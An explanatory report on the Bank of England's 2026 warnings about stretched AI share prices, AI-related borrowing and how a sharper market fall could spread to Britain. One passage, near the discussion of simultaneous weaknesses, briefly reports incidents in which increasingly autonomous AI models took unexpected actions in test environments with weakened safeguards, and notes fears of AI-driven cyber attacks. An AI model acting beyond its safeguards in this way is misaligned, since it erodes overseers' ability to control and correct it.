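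Interest rates did affect shares on particular days. American shares rose on 19 August after the US Treasury announced a step that could ease pressure from the bond market, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/19/2026* (2026). In late September, rising yields slowed the rally as the S&P 500 neared its record, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 9/24/2026* (2026). Venema's *S&P 500, Nasdaq Outperform in Historically Tough September* (2026) described the month's gains as resilience despite persistent inflation and worries about higher rates.

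The energy shock also continued, and high oil prices were another obstacle to the recovery over the period as a whole. Brent crude, the main international oil price, was above $100 a barrel on 25 September, compared with about $84 on 16 July. Hopes for a deal between the United States and Iran did help Korean shares on 23 September.

Individual investors in South Korea used the September rally to sell. On 18 September they sold a net 3.59 trillion won of shares, while SK Hynix rose 6.4%, according to Jun (2026), in *KOSPI surges 2.66% on Wall Street rally, foreign buying*. They sold another net 1.61 trillion won on the 22nd and 1.42 trillion on the 23rd. Some had probably bought near the June peak and wanted to get out with a smaller loss, which would help explain why the Kospi opened about 2% higher on both the 22nd and the 23rd and then gave up most of the gain.

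## Why did the Bank judge that a sharper correction was possible?

When the Financial Policy Committee met on 25 September 2026, American shares were again close to a record high. AI companies had already borrowed more than twice as much that year as in the whole of 2025, and government bond yields in several advanced economies had reached levels last seen in 2008. The committee judged that several weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause damage at the same time, which could make a fall in AI shares worse than July's.

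The Bank seems to have feared a broader fall more than a deeper or faster one. July's fall was already deep and fast in places, with the Kospi losing 39% in under six weeks, but the S&P 500 barely moved. In its July report, the Bank warned that a drop in AI shares could bring a "sharp" correction in share markets, particularly in the United States, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*. The 45% fall in the staff scenario also applied to American shares as a whole. A fall of that size would take the S&P 500 from its 25 September close of 7,743 to about 4,260.

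The speed of a market fall matters because borrowers need time to find cash. Financial News reports that the committee thought the financial system had coped with higher bond yields so far, and that "market adjustments have been mostly gradual". That description suits bonds, whose yields had climbed over several months, much better than Korean chip shares, where some investors in Seoul had only hours to react in late July.

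### Prices after the recovery

At just under 19 times expected earnings, the S&P 500 was cheaper by that measure in late September than before the July fall.

The excess CAPE yield, which the Bank watches, probably suggested the opposite. It uses bond yields but not forecasts, and the yield on ten-year American government bonds had risen by about 0.64 percentage points since mid-July. If half of that rise only compensated investors for higher inflation, the excess yield in the earlier example of an index with a CAPE of 40 would shrink from 0.5% to about 0.2%. Investors would be getting almost nothing extra for the risk of owning shares.

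Even at 19 times expected earnings, the S&P 500 could fall by 45% without anything unprecedented happening. That would happen if analysts cut their earnings forecasts by a quarter and investors would pay only 14 times the lower figure (0.75 × 14 ÷ 19 = 0.55). The ratio was roughly 14 at the market's low in March 2020. Either change alone would lower the index by about 25%.

When earnings forecasts are cut, the price investors will pay for each dollar of expected earnings often falls too, because they trust the forecasts less. Earnings forecasts for Micron hardly changed in July, and a cut would have made its shares fall considerably further.

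Governor Andrew Bailey made a simpler argument about prices on 1 October. Dina reported that he told the BBC everybody in AI was "currently priced to be a winner", although history showed that not everybody wins. He cited Netscape, which he described as the leader in internet search before Google. Netscape was known for its web browser, and Google's main early rivals in search included AltaVista and Yahoo. His point still holds, since all three were early leaders in a technology that succeeded.

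Suppose five companies are competing for a market in which one will end up worth $1 trillion and the others nothing. If their chances are equal, each is worth $200 billion today, ignoring the time value of money. But if the investors in each company think it has a 40% chance, the five together will cost $2 trillion. Shareholders as a group will then lose half their money even if the market grows as large as they hoped.

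This argument is weaker if several companies can win, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google did in cloud computing. Investors also distinguished between AI companies, valuing Nvidia's expected earnings much more highly than Micron's. Bailey's remark is more convincing about the total price of AI companies than about the price of each one.

Bailey said that market shocks could follow if company earnings or productivity gains fell short of expectations, according to The News International's *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026). Earnings could disappoint even if AI made businesses much more productive, because competition between AI developers might keep prices low and give customers most of the benefit. Moonshot's low price for Kimi K3 raised that possibility in July.

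### $450 billion of new debt

Companies issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt worldwide between January and early September 2026, more than double the total for all of 2025, according to Bank figures cited by Dina. The monthly pace of borrowing had therefore roughly tripled. The Turkish newspaper report *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (Oral, 2026) described this borrowing, combined with high valuations, as a new area of risk for the financial system.

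Cloud companies were among the main borrowers. The Bank estimated in November that they would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the amount in 2025. That would be about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Together with chipmakers and data-centre operators, they would borrow more through bonds than the governments of some large advanced economies, including the UK.

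The two estimates suggest that other borrowers were important too. Even if the cloud companies had issued their entire $305 billion by early September, that would be only about two-thirds of the $450 billion. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but much of the rest probably came from chipmakers and data-centre operators.

Many data-centre operators are much weaker borrowers than Microsoft or Alphabet. Suppose an operator borrows $8 billion at 7% and owes $560 million a year in interest. If it earns $1 billion a year after running costs, it can pay comfortably. If falling computing rents halve its earnings to $500 million, it can't cover the interest, let alone repay the loan. If it had raised the money by selling shares instead, it would owe no interest and would stay in business, though its shareholders would be disappointed.

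Debt also makes a company's shares more sensitive to bad news. If a business worth $100 billion has no debt and loses 20% of its value, its shares also fall by 20%. If it owes $40 billion, the same loss takes the value of its shares from $60 billion to $40 billion, a fall of a third. The effect is small for the largest cloud companies, whose debts are modest compared with their market value, but it can be large for a company that builds data centres mainly with borrowed money.

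A fall in shares could do more lasting harm if it made lenders unwilling to finance AI. Amazon and Microsoft stood by their spending plans in July, but companies with less cash can stick to theirs only while they can borrow. If lenders refused, data-centre operators would cancel orders, chipmakers would sell less, and analysts would cut the earnings forecasts that support chip shares. Lower share prices could then make lenders even more cautious.

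Debt figures leave out some of the cloud companies' obligations. The Bank put their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion when it added leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit to the debt they had already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This total is not a forecast of losses, since much of the money would pay for buildings and equipment the companies expect to use. A firm commitment to buy chips makes a chipmaker's revenue safer, but it leaves the buyer less able to cut costs if demand for AI disappoints.

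### Weaknesses that could strike together

Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers on 31 August as chair of the Financial Stability Board. He warned that the borrowing behind the AI boom could "amplify a future market correction" (Alencar, 2026, *Andrew Bailey warns markets are not ready for the rise (or fall)*). He also listed heavy government borrowing, problems in private credit and "stretched" AI prices as weaknesses, and feared that a large shock could expose several at once.

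The committee had found in June that investors were also borrowing much more to hold shares. An investor who can't meet a margin call has to sell shares, and an AI company that can't borrow has to cut spending or default. A bank can be exposed to both if, for example, it lends to a data-centre operator, to a hedge fund that owns the operator's shares and to a private credit fund that has also lent to the operator. Each loan may look safe on its own, but if the operator failed, the bank could lose money on all three.

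These links make simultaneous losses much more likely, even if each weakness is no worse than before. Suppose shares, private credit and government bonds each have a one in ten chance of serious trouble in a year. If they are independent, the chance of trouble in all three is one in a thousand. If trouble in shares raises the chance of trouble in private credit to 50%, and trouble in both raises the chance for government bonds to 50%, the chance of trouble in all three rises to one in forty (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5).

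Rising borrowing costs were the clearest common link in September. Higher government bond yields make borrowing more expensive for AI companies building data centres, for companies that borrow from private credit funds, and for governments. A government that already pays more on its debt has less room to support the economy in a crisis.

High yields also make bonds less dependable as protection for investors. Suppose a fund holds 60% of its money in shares and 40% in government bonds. If shares fall 20% and bonds rise 5% because investors seek safety, the fund loses 10%. If inflation instead drives bond prices down 10%, the fund loses 16%. A fund that has borrowed may then have to sell both shares and bonds.

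Higher yields have more room to fall, though. If a collapse in AI shares threatened a recession, central banks could cut interest rates, and bond prices would probably rise. The worst case for investors would require inflation to stay high enough to prevent those cuts, which might happen if war kept oil as expensive as it was in September.

The committee had given a similar warning six months earlier. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) judged that the war's effect on the world economy had already made it more likely that several weaknesses would cause losses together. In September, the committee thought the likelihood had risen again since its June meeting. It published no probability for either date, so outsiders can't tell whether the risk went from one in a hundred to one in fifty or from one in ten to one in five.

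AI might also cause the shock. According to Financial News, the committee noted incidents between July and September in which increasingly autonomous models took unexpected actions in test environments with weakened safeguards. Bailey had told the G20 that advanced models could change the speed, scale and cost of cyber attacks, and that this could damage confidence in markets. An attack that disabled a large bank or exchange while shares were falling would be particularly harmful because investors might be unable to sell or to meet margin calls.

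Bailey developed this concern in an essay published the same day as the committee's record. He argued that society should keep the ability to intervene in how advanced AI systems operate, and that rigorous testing was a better starting point than regulation. Testing could reduce the risk of a cyber attack, but it would not address the price of AI shares or the debt behind them.

### How a larger fall would reach Britain

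The 2.2% loss of UK output in the Bank's scenario would be roughly £66 billion in an economy that produces about £3 trillion a year. More expensive credit would cause more of that loss than lower share prices would.

#### Hedge funds and their banks

Banks that lend to hedge funds lose money when prices fall faster than the banks can sell the collateral. In the earlier example, a fund borrows $300 to hold $400 of shares. If the shares fall 30%, to $280, before the bank can act, selling them all leaves it $20 short. If they fall as far over several months, the bank has time to demand cash or sell the shares while they are still worth more than the loan.

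A slow fall of 45% could therefore cost these banks less than a sudden fall of 30%. A sudden fall would probably also make trading harder, since several banks might be trying to sell the same shares. The losses would affect Britain most directly if the banks that took them also lend to British households and firms.

Hedge funds also link chip shares to the gilt market. They often finance gilts through repo, in which a fund sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later at a slightly higher price, in effect taking a short-term loan secured on the bond. Financial News reports that hedge funds' leverage in the gilt market was stable in September but still high, and that the committee saw a continuing risk of a sharp adjustment there.

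A large fund that lost money on AI shares might sell gilts to raise cash, because gilts are usually easy to sell. If many funds did so at once, gilt prices would fall and yields would rise. Banks base fixed mortgage rates partly on gilt yields, so losses on American chip shares could make mortgages more expensive for British borrowers. Investors looking for safety would buy gilts, which would push yields down, and it is hard to know in advance which effect would be stronger.

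#### Companies that borrow

In the scenario, borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points, which would add £350,000 a year to the interest bill of a firm refinancing £10 million. This could happen even to a firm with no connection to AI, because investors who have lost money on data-centre bonds may demand more interest from every company or have less to lend.

The Business Index's *Bank of England Boss Warns AI Markets Have Priced Every Company* (2026) lists UK borrowing costs, pensions and small firms among the areas likely to suffer in a correction. Small British firms rarely issue bonds, so they would be affected mainly through their banks. A bank that pays more for funding, or has taken losses elsewhere, may raise interest rates on loans or turn down more applicants.

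AI companies could also make credit more expensive even without a crash. If they issue about 8% of all highly rated corporate bonds, other companies have to compete with them for investors' money. A collapse in AI borrowing would eventually remove that competition and could make credit cheaper, but probably only after the initial panic had passed.

#### Pensions and household wealth

Many British workers save for retirement through global share funds. Suppose a saver has a £50,000 pension pot with £40,000 in such a fund, about half of it in S&P 500 companies. If the S&P 500 fell 45% and every other share held its value, the saver would lose about £9,000, or 18% of the pot. Falls in other shares would add to the loss, while a stronger dollar would offset part of it.

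People who feel poorer tend to spend less. Economists usually put the effect at a few pence a year for each pound of lost wealth. At three pence, the saver in the example would cut spending by £270 a year. The real effect might well be smaller, because people decades from retirement can't yet spend their pensions and may not check what they are worth.

In older pension schemes that promise a fixed income, the employer has to make up a shortfall, so members don't bear investment losses directly. Many of these schemes hold mostly bonds, which limits their losses when shares fall but exposes them to trouble in the gilt market. In September 2022, gilt prices fell so fast that schemes that had borrowed to increase their holdings had to sell gilts to meet demands for collateral. The Bank bought gilts to stop these sales from pushing prices down further.

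#### Investment

Lower share prices also make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares. A company that needs £100 million has to issue ten million new shares if they trade at £10. If the price falls 45% to £5.50, it has to issue about 18 million and give up a much larger part of its future profits. It may well postpone a new factory instead.

Investment in AI would probably fall too. Cloud companies might delay data centres in Britain, which would reduce work for builders and electricity suppliers. This would matter less to Britain than to South Korea or Taiwan, because British firms make few of the chips and machines that go into a data centre. A downturn in Britain's main trading partners could easily do it more damage.

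### What the committee did

The committee kept the countercyclical capital buffer at 2%. It judged that UK banks had enough capital and plenty of cash and other assets they could sell quickly. According to Financial News, their underlying return on tangible equity (roughly, profit as a share of shareholders' money, excluding intangible assets such as goodwill) rose to 17.1% in the second quarter. At that rate, a bank with £10 billion of such equity could absorb £1.71 billion of losses a year from its profits without reducing its capital. Losses on existing loans were also low.

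One reason to leave the buffer at 2% while risks were rising is that it depends on lending in the UK, and most AI companies and their investors are elsewhere. A higher rate would also have made credit more expensive for British households and firms that were already paying more to borrow. And the committee could still cut the existing rate to zero in a crisis.

The case for a higher buffer is that banks can build capital most easily when they are profitable. Raising the rate to 2.5% would require another £500 million of capital for every £100 billion of risk-weighted UK lending. That isn't much compared with a return of 17.1%, and the higher rate would give the committee more to release later. The committee has acknowledged that it has to weigh more expensive credit against fewer and less severe crises.

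Other recent decisions had moved towards lower capital requirements. In December 2025 the committee cut its benchmark for the banking system's main capital requirement, known as Tier 1, from about 14% of risk-weighted assets to about 13%. The committee could defend the cut by pointing to banks' stress test results, but it fits poorly with repeated warnings that risks were growing.

The committee's plans for the leverage ratio are more directly relevant to AI shares. This rule requires a bank to hold a minimum amount of capital relative to its total exposures, however safe they appear. If the minimum is 4%, a bank with £40 billion of capital can have at most £1,000 billion of exposures. The rule is a backstop in case the bank or its regulators have misjudged the risks.

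Lending to hedge funds is one of the activities most likely to be constrained by the leverage ratio. A £1 billion loan secured on shares may count as only £100 million after weighting for risk, because the bank can sell the shares if the fund doesn't pay. A 13% requirement on that weighted amount comes to £13 million of capital, while a 4% leverage ratio applies to the full loan and requires £40 million. A looser leverage ratio could therefore make such lending much more attractive to banks.

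In June the committee said it intended to consult on reforms that would make the leverage rules "more proportionate and better targeted", in Financial News' summary. The proposals could raise leverage capacity by about 5% at UK banks with large trading businesses. The bank in the example could then add £50 billion of exposures without raising more capital. The committee judged that the increase in bank leverage would be meaningful if banks used all of the extra capacity.

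The committee also assessed that the reforms it was considering could increase hedge funds' borrowing through prime brokers. That would make losses for those brokers more likely, as well as the sharp corrections in share prices that the committee was warning about. The usual argument for such reforms is that banks close to their leverage limit may stop trading gilts or lending against them during a market panic, when other investors most need them to continue.

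The reforms could make the financial system safer if banks kept the extra room in reserve for a crisis, when they could use it to help steady markets. But banks that lent it to hedge funds during a boom would enter the next fall with larger loans and no more room than before. The Bank doesn't expect to begin its consultation until early 2027.

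## How well does the warning stand up?

The Bank of England's warning described well what would make a fall in AI shares worse, but it was little help in predicting when one would come. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had warned about AI companies' share prices since October 2025, including just before chip shares had their best quarter on record. A broader fall than July's did follow the committee's September 2026 meeting. The S&P 500, which barely moved in July, lost about 12% between 6 October and 20 November. That was roughly a quarter of the 45% fall in the Bank's scenario, and the index regained more than two-fifths of the loss within a week.

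### Five warnings

On 2 October 2025 the committee judged that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. Shares looked "stretched" on several measures, especially shares in technology companies focused on AI, according to the Bank of England record of the meeting. The S&P 500 traded at 25 times expected earnings, and its five largest companies made up nearly 30% of its value, more than at any time in 50 years. The committee also listed possible triggers for a fall: disappointing progress or adoption of AI, stronger competition, shortages of power, data or materials, and breakthroughs that changed how much hardware AI needs.

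The S&P 500 closed at about 6,715 on the day of that meeting and ended the year 2% higher. The Kospi was at about 3,550 that day, and even its July 2026 low was 58% above that level.

In December the Bank of England also warned about debt. It expected outside investors to finance about half of the planned spending on AI, mostly through loans and bonds, so a fall in share prices could come with losses for lenders. The warning accompanied the first cut in British banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis, according to The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*.

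Early in 2026 investors sold shares in cloud companies, because of the companies' growing debts and uncertain returns, and in software companies whose products AI might replace. The Bank of England cited both episodes in the record it published in April, which called the valuations of American AI companies "particularly stretched". The chip index then rose 87.8% in three months. Anyone who sold chip shares because of that warning missed the whole rise, and even at July's low the index was more than a third above its level at the end of March.

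The July warning, published before the worst of that month's falls, was more specific. The Bank of England said good earnings had helped to raise share prices, but judged that concentration, crowded positions and borrowed money would make any fall larger. The fifth warning came out on 30 September, six days before the S&P 500 reached its record.

### Could the Bank have been right by chance?

A committee that warns at every meeting will eventually be followed by a fall, whether or not it knows anything. The chip index had fallen by more than 20% six times in the previous ten years, or 0.6 times a year. If such falls come at random at a rate of r a year, the chance of at least one in t years is:

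1 − e^(−rt)

On this basis, a committee with no insight that issued its first warning in October 2025 and kept warning would have had about a 39% chance of looking right about chip shares by the end of July 2026.

A warning helps with timing only if it is more common before falls than before calm periods. The Bank's warnings preceded a quiet autumn in 2025, a record rise in the spring and two falls in the second half of 2026, so the objection is correct about timing.

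A lucky guess about timing would not explain why the July warning also closely fitted the details of events in Seoul, where leverage and concentration mattered so much. The October 2025 list of possible causes did fairly well too. Kimi K3 brought stronger competition in July, and OpenAI's revenue disappointed investors in December. But the list was broad enough to cover most bad news about AI, and it didn't include the scandal at Nvidia that hurt the company's shares in November.

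The usual reply is that the committee isn't trying to time the market. Its stated aim is a financial system that can "absorb rather than amplify shocks". Suppose keeping extra cash costs a fund £1 million a year and would save it £20 million in losses from forced sales during a crash. Holding the cash is worthwhile if the chance of a crash is more than one in twenty a year, even though the money will look wasted in most years.

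This is a good reply, but it means the warnings should be judged by whether anyone prepared. In March the committee asked financial firms to test themselves against further sudden price falls and a breakdown in the usual relationships between markets. Hedge funds' balances with prime brokers were already at a record. By June, leverage in share markets had grown substantially, so hedge funds evidently did not respond to the warnings by borrowing less.

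Rules seem to have worked better than warnings. Pension schemes that borrow to hold gilts came through the bond market's fall in March 2026 without serious trouble, and the Bank partly credited the cash buffers that regulators had required since the 2022 crisis. No similar rule applied to the hedge funds that were borrowing to buy chip shares.

### Three earlier falls

July's fall in chip shares was deep, but it was short compared with the collapse of 2000 to 2002. It looks more like the fall of April 2025, when President Trump announced tariffs on most of America's trading partners. The table uses closing prices, and the figures for chip shares before 2026 are approximate.

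| Fall | S&P 500 | Chip index | Time from peak to low | When the S&P 500 regained its peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-com collapse, 2000–02 | −49% | more than −80% | 2½ years | 2007 |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | −2% | −9% | mostly one day | about three weeks later |
| Tariffs, February–April 2025 | −19% | about −33% | seven weeks | late June 2025 |
| July 2026 | less than −10% | −29% | five weeks | by 6 October 2026 |

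The DeepSeek fall involved the least leverage. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, but there was little sign of forced selling on the scale of July 2026. The big cloud companies later raised their spending plans, which removed the main worry about chip demand.

Borrowed money played a larger part in April 2025. The S&P 500 lost more than 10% in two days, and hedge funds rushed to cut their positions. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about half a percentage point in the following week, so investors who had counted on bonds to offset their losses on shares lost money on both. July's fall didn't spread to bonds in this way.

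The fall ended on 9 April, when Trump paused most of the tariffs. The chip index rose almost 19% that day, slightly more than the Kospi gained on 31 July 2026. In both cases, something that had been pushing prices down suddenly stopped. In April 2025 it was the tariff policy, and in July 2026 it was probably a hedge fund's forced sales.

Nothing like that could have ended the dot-com collapse, because technology companies were losing customers. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that ran the internet, held a position similar to Nvidia's today. Its sales grew rapidly until telecoms companies, many of them deep in debt, stopped ordering. Cisco wrote off more than $2 billion of unsold stock in 2001. Its shares lost nearly 90% of their value and did not return to their 2000 peak until December 2025.

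Margin lending was part of the dot-com bubble too. American investors' margin loans grew by more than three-quarters in the year to March 2000. But margin calls usually force sales within days, so they can't explain why prices kept falling for two and a half years. Telecoms companies' debts did more lasting damage. WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was the largest corporate bankruptcy in American history at that time.

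The July 2026 fall is evidence of how leverage and concentration can speed up a decline, but it offers little evidence about a decline like the dot-com collapse. Analysts hardly changed their earnings forecasts for Micron, the cloud companies kept spending, and AI companies could still borrow. Citadel was also willing to buy most of a troubled hedge fund's portfolio in one deal, but in a longer fall such a buyer might have been in trouble too.

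### October to December 2026

The S&P 500 reached its record high of about 7,817 on 6 October. By early November it had fallen for four weeks in a row, and the week to 6 November was its worst since the tariff fall, according to Ehsan's *The S&P 500 Just Had Its Worst Week* (2026). Most of that week's fall came on Thursday 5 November. Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described a "wipeout" that day in shares tied to building data centres.

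The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.52% that day, its biggest fall in 19 months (Radar Digital, *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff*, 2026). Micron lost more than 17%, as did AMD, which competes with Nvidia. Nvidia fell 9.26%, bringing its loss since its October record to nearly $1.4 trillion (Puri, *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*, 2026). The 30 companies in the chip index had together lost $2.2 trillion in July.

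Nvidia then had troubles of its own. Its board was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and chips worth billions of dollars had reportedly reached China. By 11 November its shares had had their worst five days since 2022, worse than after DeepSeek (Ehsan, 2026, *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*). The wider market recovered a little that week, and the Nasdaq finished it higher despite falling on the Friday (Kiplinger, *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up*).

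The worst week of the autumn followed. The S&P 500 fell 8.6%, from 7,561.67 on 13 November, the close given in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026), to 6,910.39 on 20 November. The Nasdaq fell 10%. Investors were worried about spending on data centres, new American limits on chip exports and an official inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026). Candidates who wanted to slow the building of data centres had also done well in the midterm elections.

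On Friday 20 November alone, the chip index fell 10.7% and Nvidia fell 13.8% (NPR, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026). By then Huang had lost his job. The S&P 500 was in its first correction since March 2025, which confirms that July's fall was not a correction for the whole index.

Anthropic had gone public the day before in the largest initial public offering ever. The offering price was $83 a share. The shares briefly reached $115.10 on their first day and closed at $88.30 on the Friday. An AI developer could evidently still raise a great deal of money during a rout, which would have been much harder in 2001.

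Prices rebounded on Monday 23 November with the S&P 500's best day since April 2025. The index gained 5.6% over the week (KSL, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, 2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang in the same week, which may have helped. Investors were still divided between bargain hunters and those worried about AI's costs and borrowing (Reuters, *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). The main American indices rose again on the 30th but still ended November lower (Revell, *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note*, 2026).

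AI shares fell again on Friday 4 December. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November. It had hardly grown in two months and was nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.81% after a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. AMD fell 8.02%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Oracle, which supplies OpenAI with computing capacity, fell to its lowest price in more than three years.

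The day's losses wiped out the S&P 500's gain for the week (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026). The index closed at 7,297.07, about 7% below its October record.

The autumn fall was clearly worse than July's for American shares as a whole, with the S&P 500 down about 12% from its peak and the Nasdaq down at least 16%. The chip index lost 10.7% on 20 November, compared with 6.3% on 1 July. July was worse in Seoul. The Kospi lost 7.95% in the week to 20 November, less than it had lost on 28 July alone, although the government still prepared a fund to support share prices.

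The difference in New York came largely from Nvidia, which helped steady the S&P 500 in July but fell with the memory makers in November. Nvidia is so large that the rest of the market could not easily offset its fall. An investor who concluded from July that the index was safe from a fall in AI shares would have been relying on Nvidia to hold up again.

### The Bank's November report

The Bank of England published its next *Financial Stability Report* on 26 November, six days after the low. It described "repeated swings" in what investors expected AI companies to earn and linked them to uncertainty about how fast companies would build data centres and how much profit the investment would eventually bring. Shares still looked expensive on some measures despite the steep fall, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), an account of the report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞.

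The Bank was more worried about how companies were paying for the boom. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and judged that this made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Much of the money passes through special purpose vehicles, separate companies set up to own and finance a single project. Morningstar reported that cloud companies support these vehicles with leases and guarantees.

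Suppose a financing vehicle borrows $10 billion to build a data centre. A cloud company rents the building for five years and promises to make up the difference if the building is worth less than $6 billion when the lease ends. Depending on the accounting rules, the cloud company may not have to count the loan as its own debt. If demand for AI collapses and the building sells for $2 billion, the cloud company owes $4 billion, probably when its other AI investments are also losing money.

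A lender who looks only at the cloud company's reported debt could therefore underestimate what the company might have to pay. The problem is worse if the company has made similar promises to several vehicles, each with different lenders. Circular deals such as Nvidia's proposed guarantee for OpenAI add to the problem.

The Bank expected AI companies to need even more finance in 2027. It also thought their borrowing might be pushing up interest rates worldwide. If so, that borrowing is raising the discount rate that investors apply to the companies' future profits.

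Other officials gave similar warnings that month. On 9 November, Governor Bailey credited AI investment with helping the British economy but named delayed profits and weakening public trust among the dangers (EconoTimes, *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, 2026). On 18 November, the European Central Bank listed high AI valuations among the risks to the euro area (EconoTimes, *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability*, 2026). This agreement only modestly supports the Bank of England's view, since central banks look at much the same data and read one another's reports.

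### The case against a sharper fall

Profits are the best reason to doubt that AI shares will fall much further. The S&P 500 traded at 25 times expected earnings in October 2025 and just under 19 times in late September 2026, even though the index had risen by about 15%. If the two ratios are comparable, analysts' earnings forecasts grew by about half in a year. Most of the dot-com companies with the most extreme prices had no profits. BigGo Finance reported that analysts blamed November's worst week on investors' changing view of risk, not on collapsing earnings.

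But chipmakers' profits come from their customers' spending, and Cisco's results were also excellent until its customers stopped buying. OpenAI's revenue is a better test of whether the spending will pay off, because it shows what businesses and the public will pay for AI. That revenue was flat for two months after years of rapid growth. The figures cover one company over a short period, and rivals may have taken some of its customers. The slowdown is still more worrying than anything investors learned in July, when the doubts about AI demand were mostly speculation.

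Optimists could also point out that the chip index ended July still up almost 60% for the year. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, remained hopeful about the wider market in November. He thought investors were giving up on the idea that unlimited AI spending could support it, but he didn't think the rise in share prices that began in 2022 was over.

Past gains don't stop prices from falling, though. The Nasdaq was up about 10% for the year at the end of July, but by 20 November it was down almost 3% for the year. Large gains also leave investors with more to lose. Many people who owned AI shares in the summer had bought them recently, some with borrowed money.

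The quick recoveries offer only limited reassurance, because sharp rebounds are also common during long declines. BigGo Finance noted that the S&P 500 has usually rebounded sharply after losing 5% or more in a week, and it did so again in late November. But the Nasdaq's largest one-day gain ever, 14%, came on 3 January 2001, and the index then lost more than half its value before reaching its low.

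The limited spillover to other markets is harder to dismiss. On 20 November most shares outside technology rose, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 5.04% to 4.93%, so bonds gave investors some protection. The Bank itself found that the autumn's falls had little effect on other markets, even though some hedge funds made the falls worse by cutting their borrowing.

One day earlier, by contrast, more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). Over the first four days of that week, the Dow, which has fewer technology companies than the Nasdaq, lost 6.2%, while the Nasdaq lost 5%. The Bank also warned that the selling could still spread to government bonds in a more severe shock.

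Central banks may have less room to help than in earlier falls. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 85,000. AI shares fell on the day those figures came out, but futures prices that day still implied a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates the following week.
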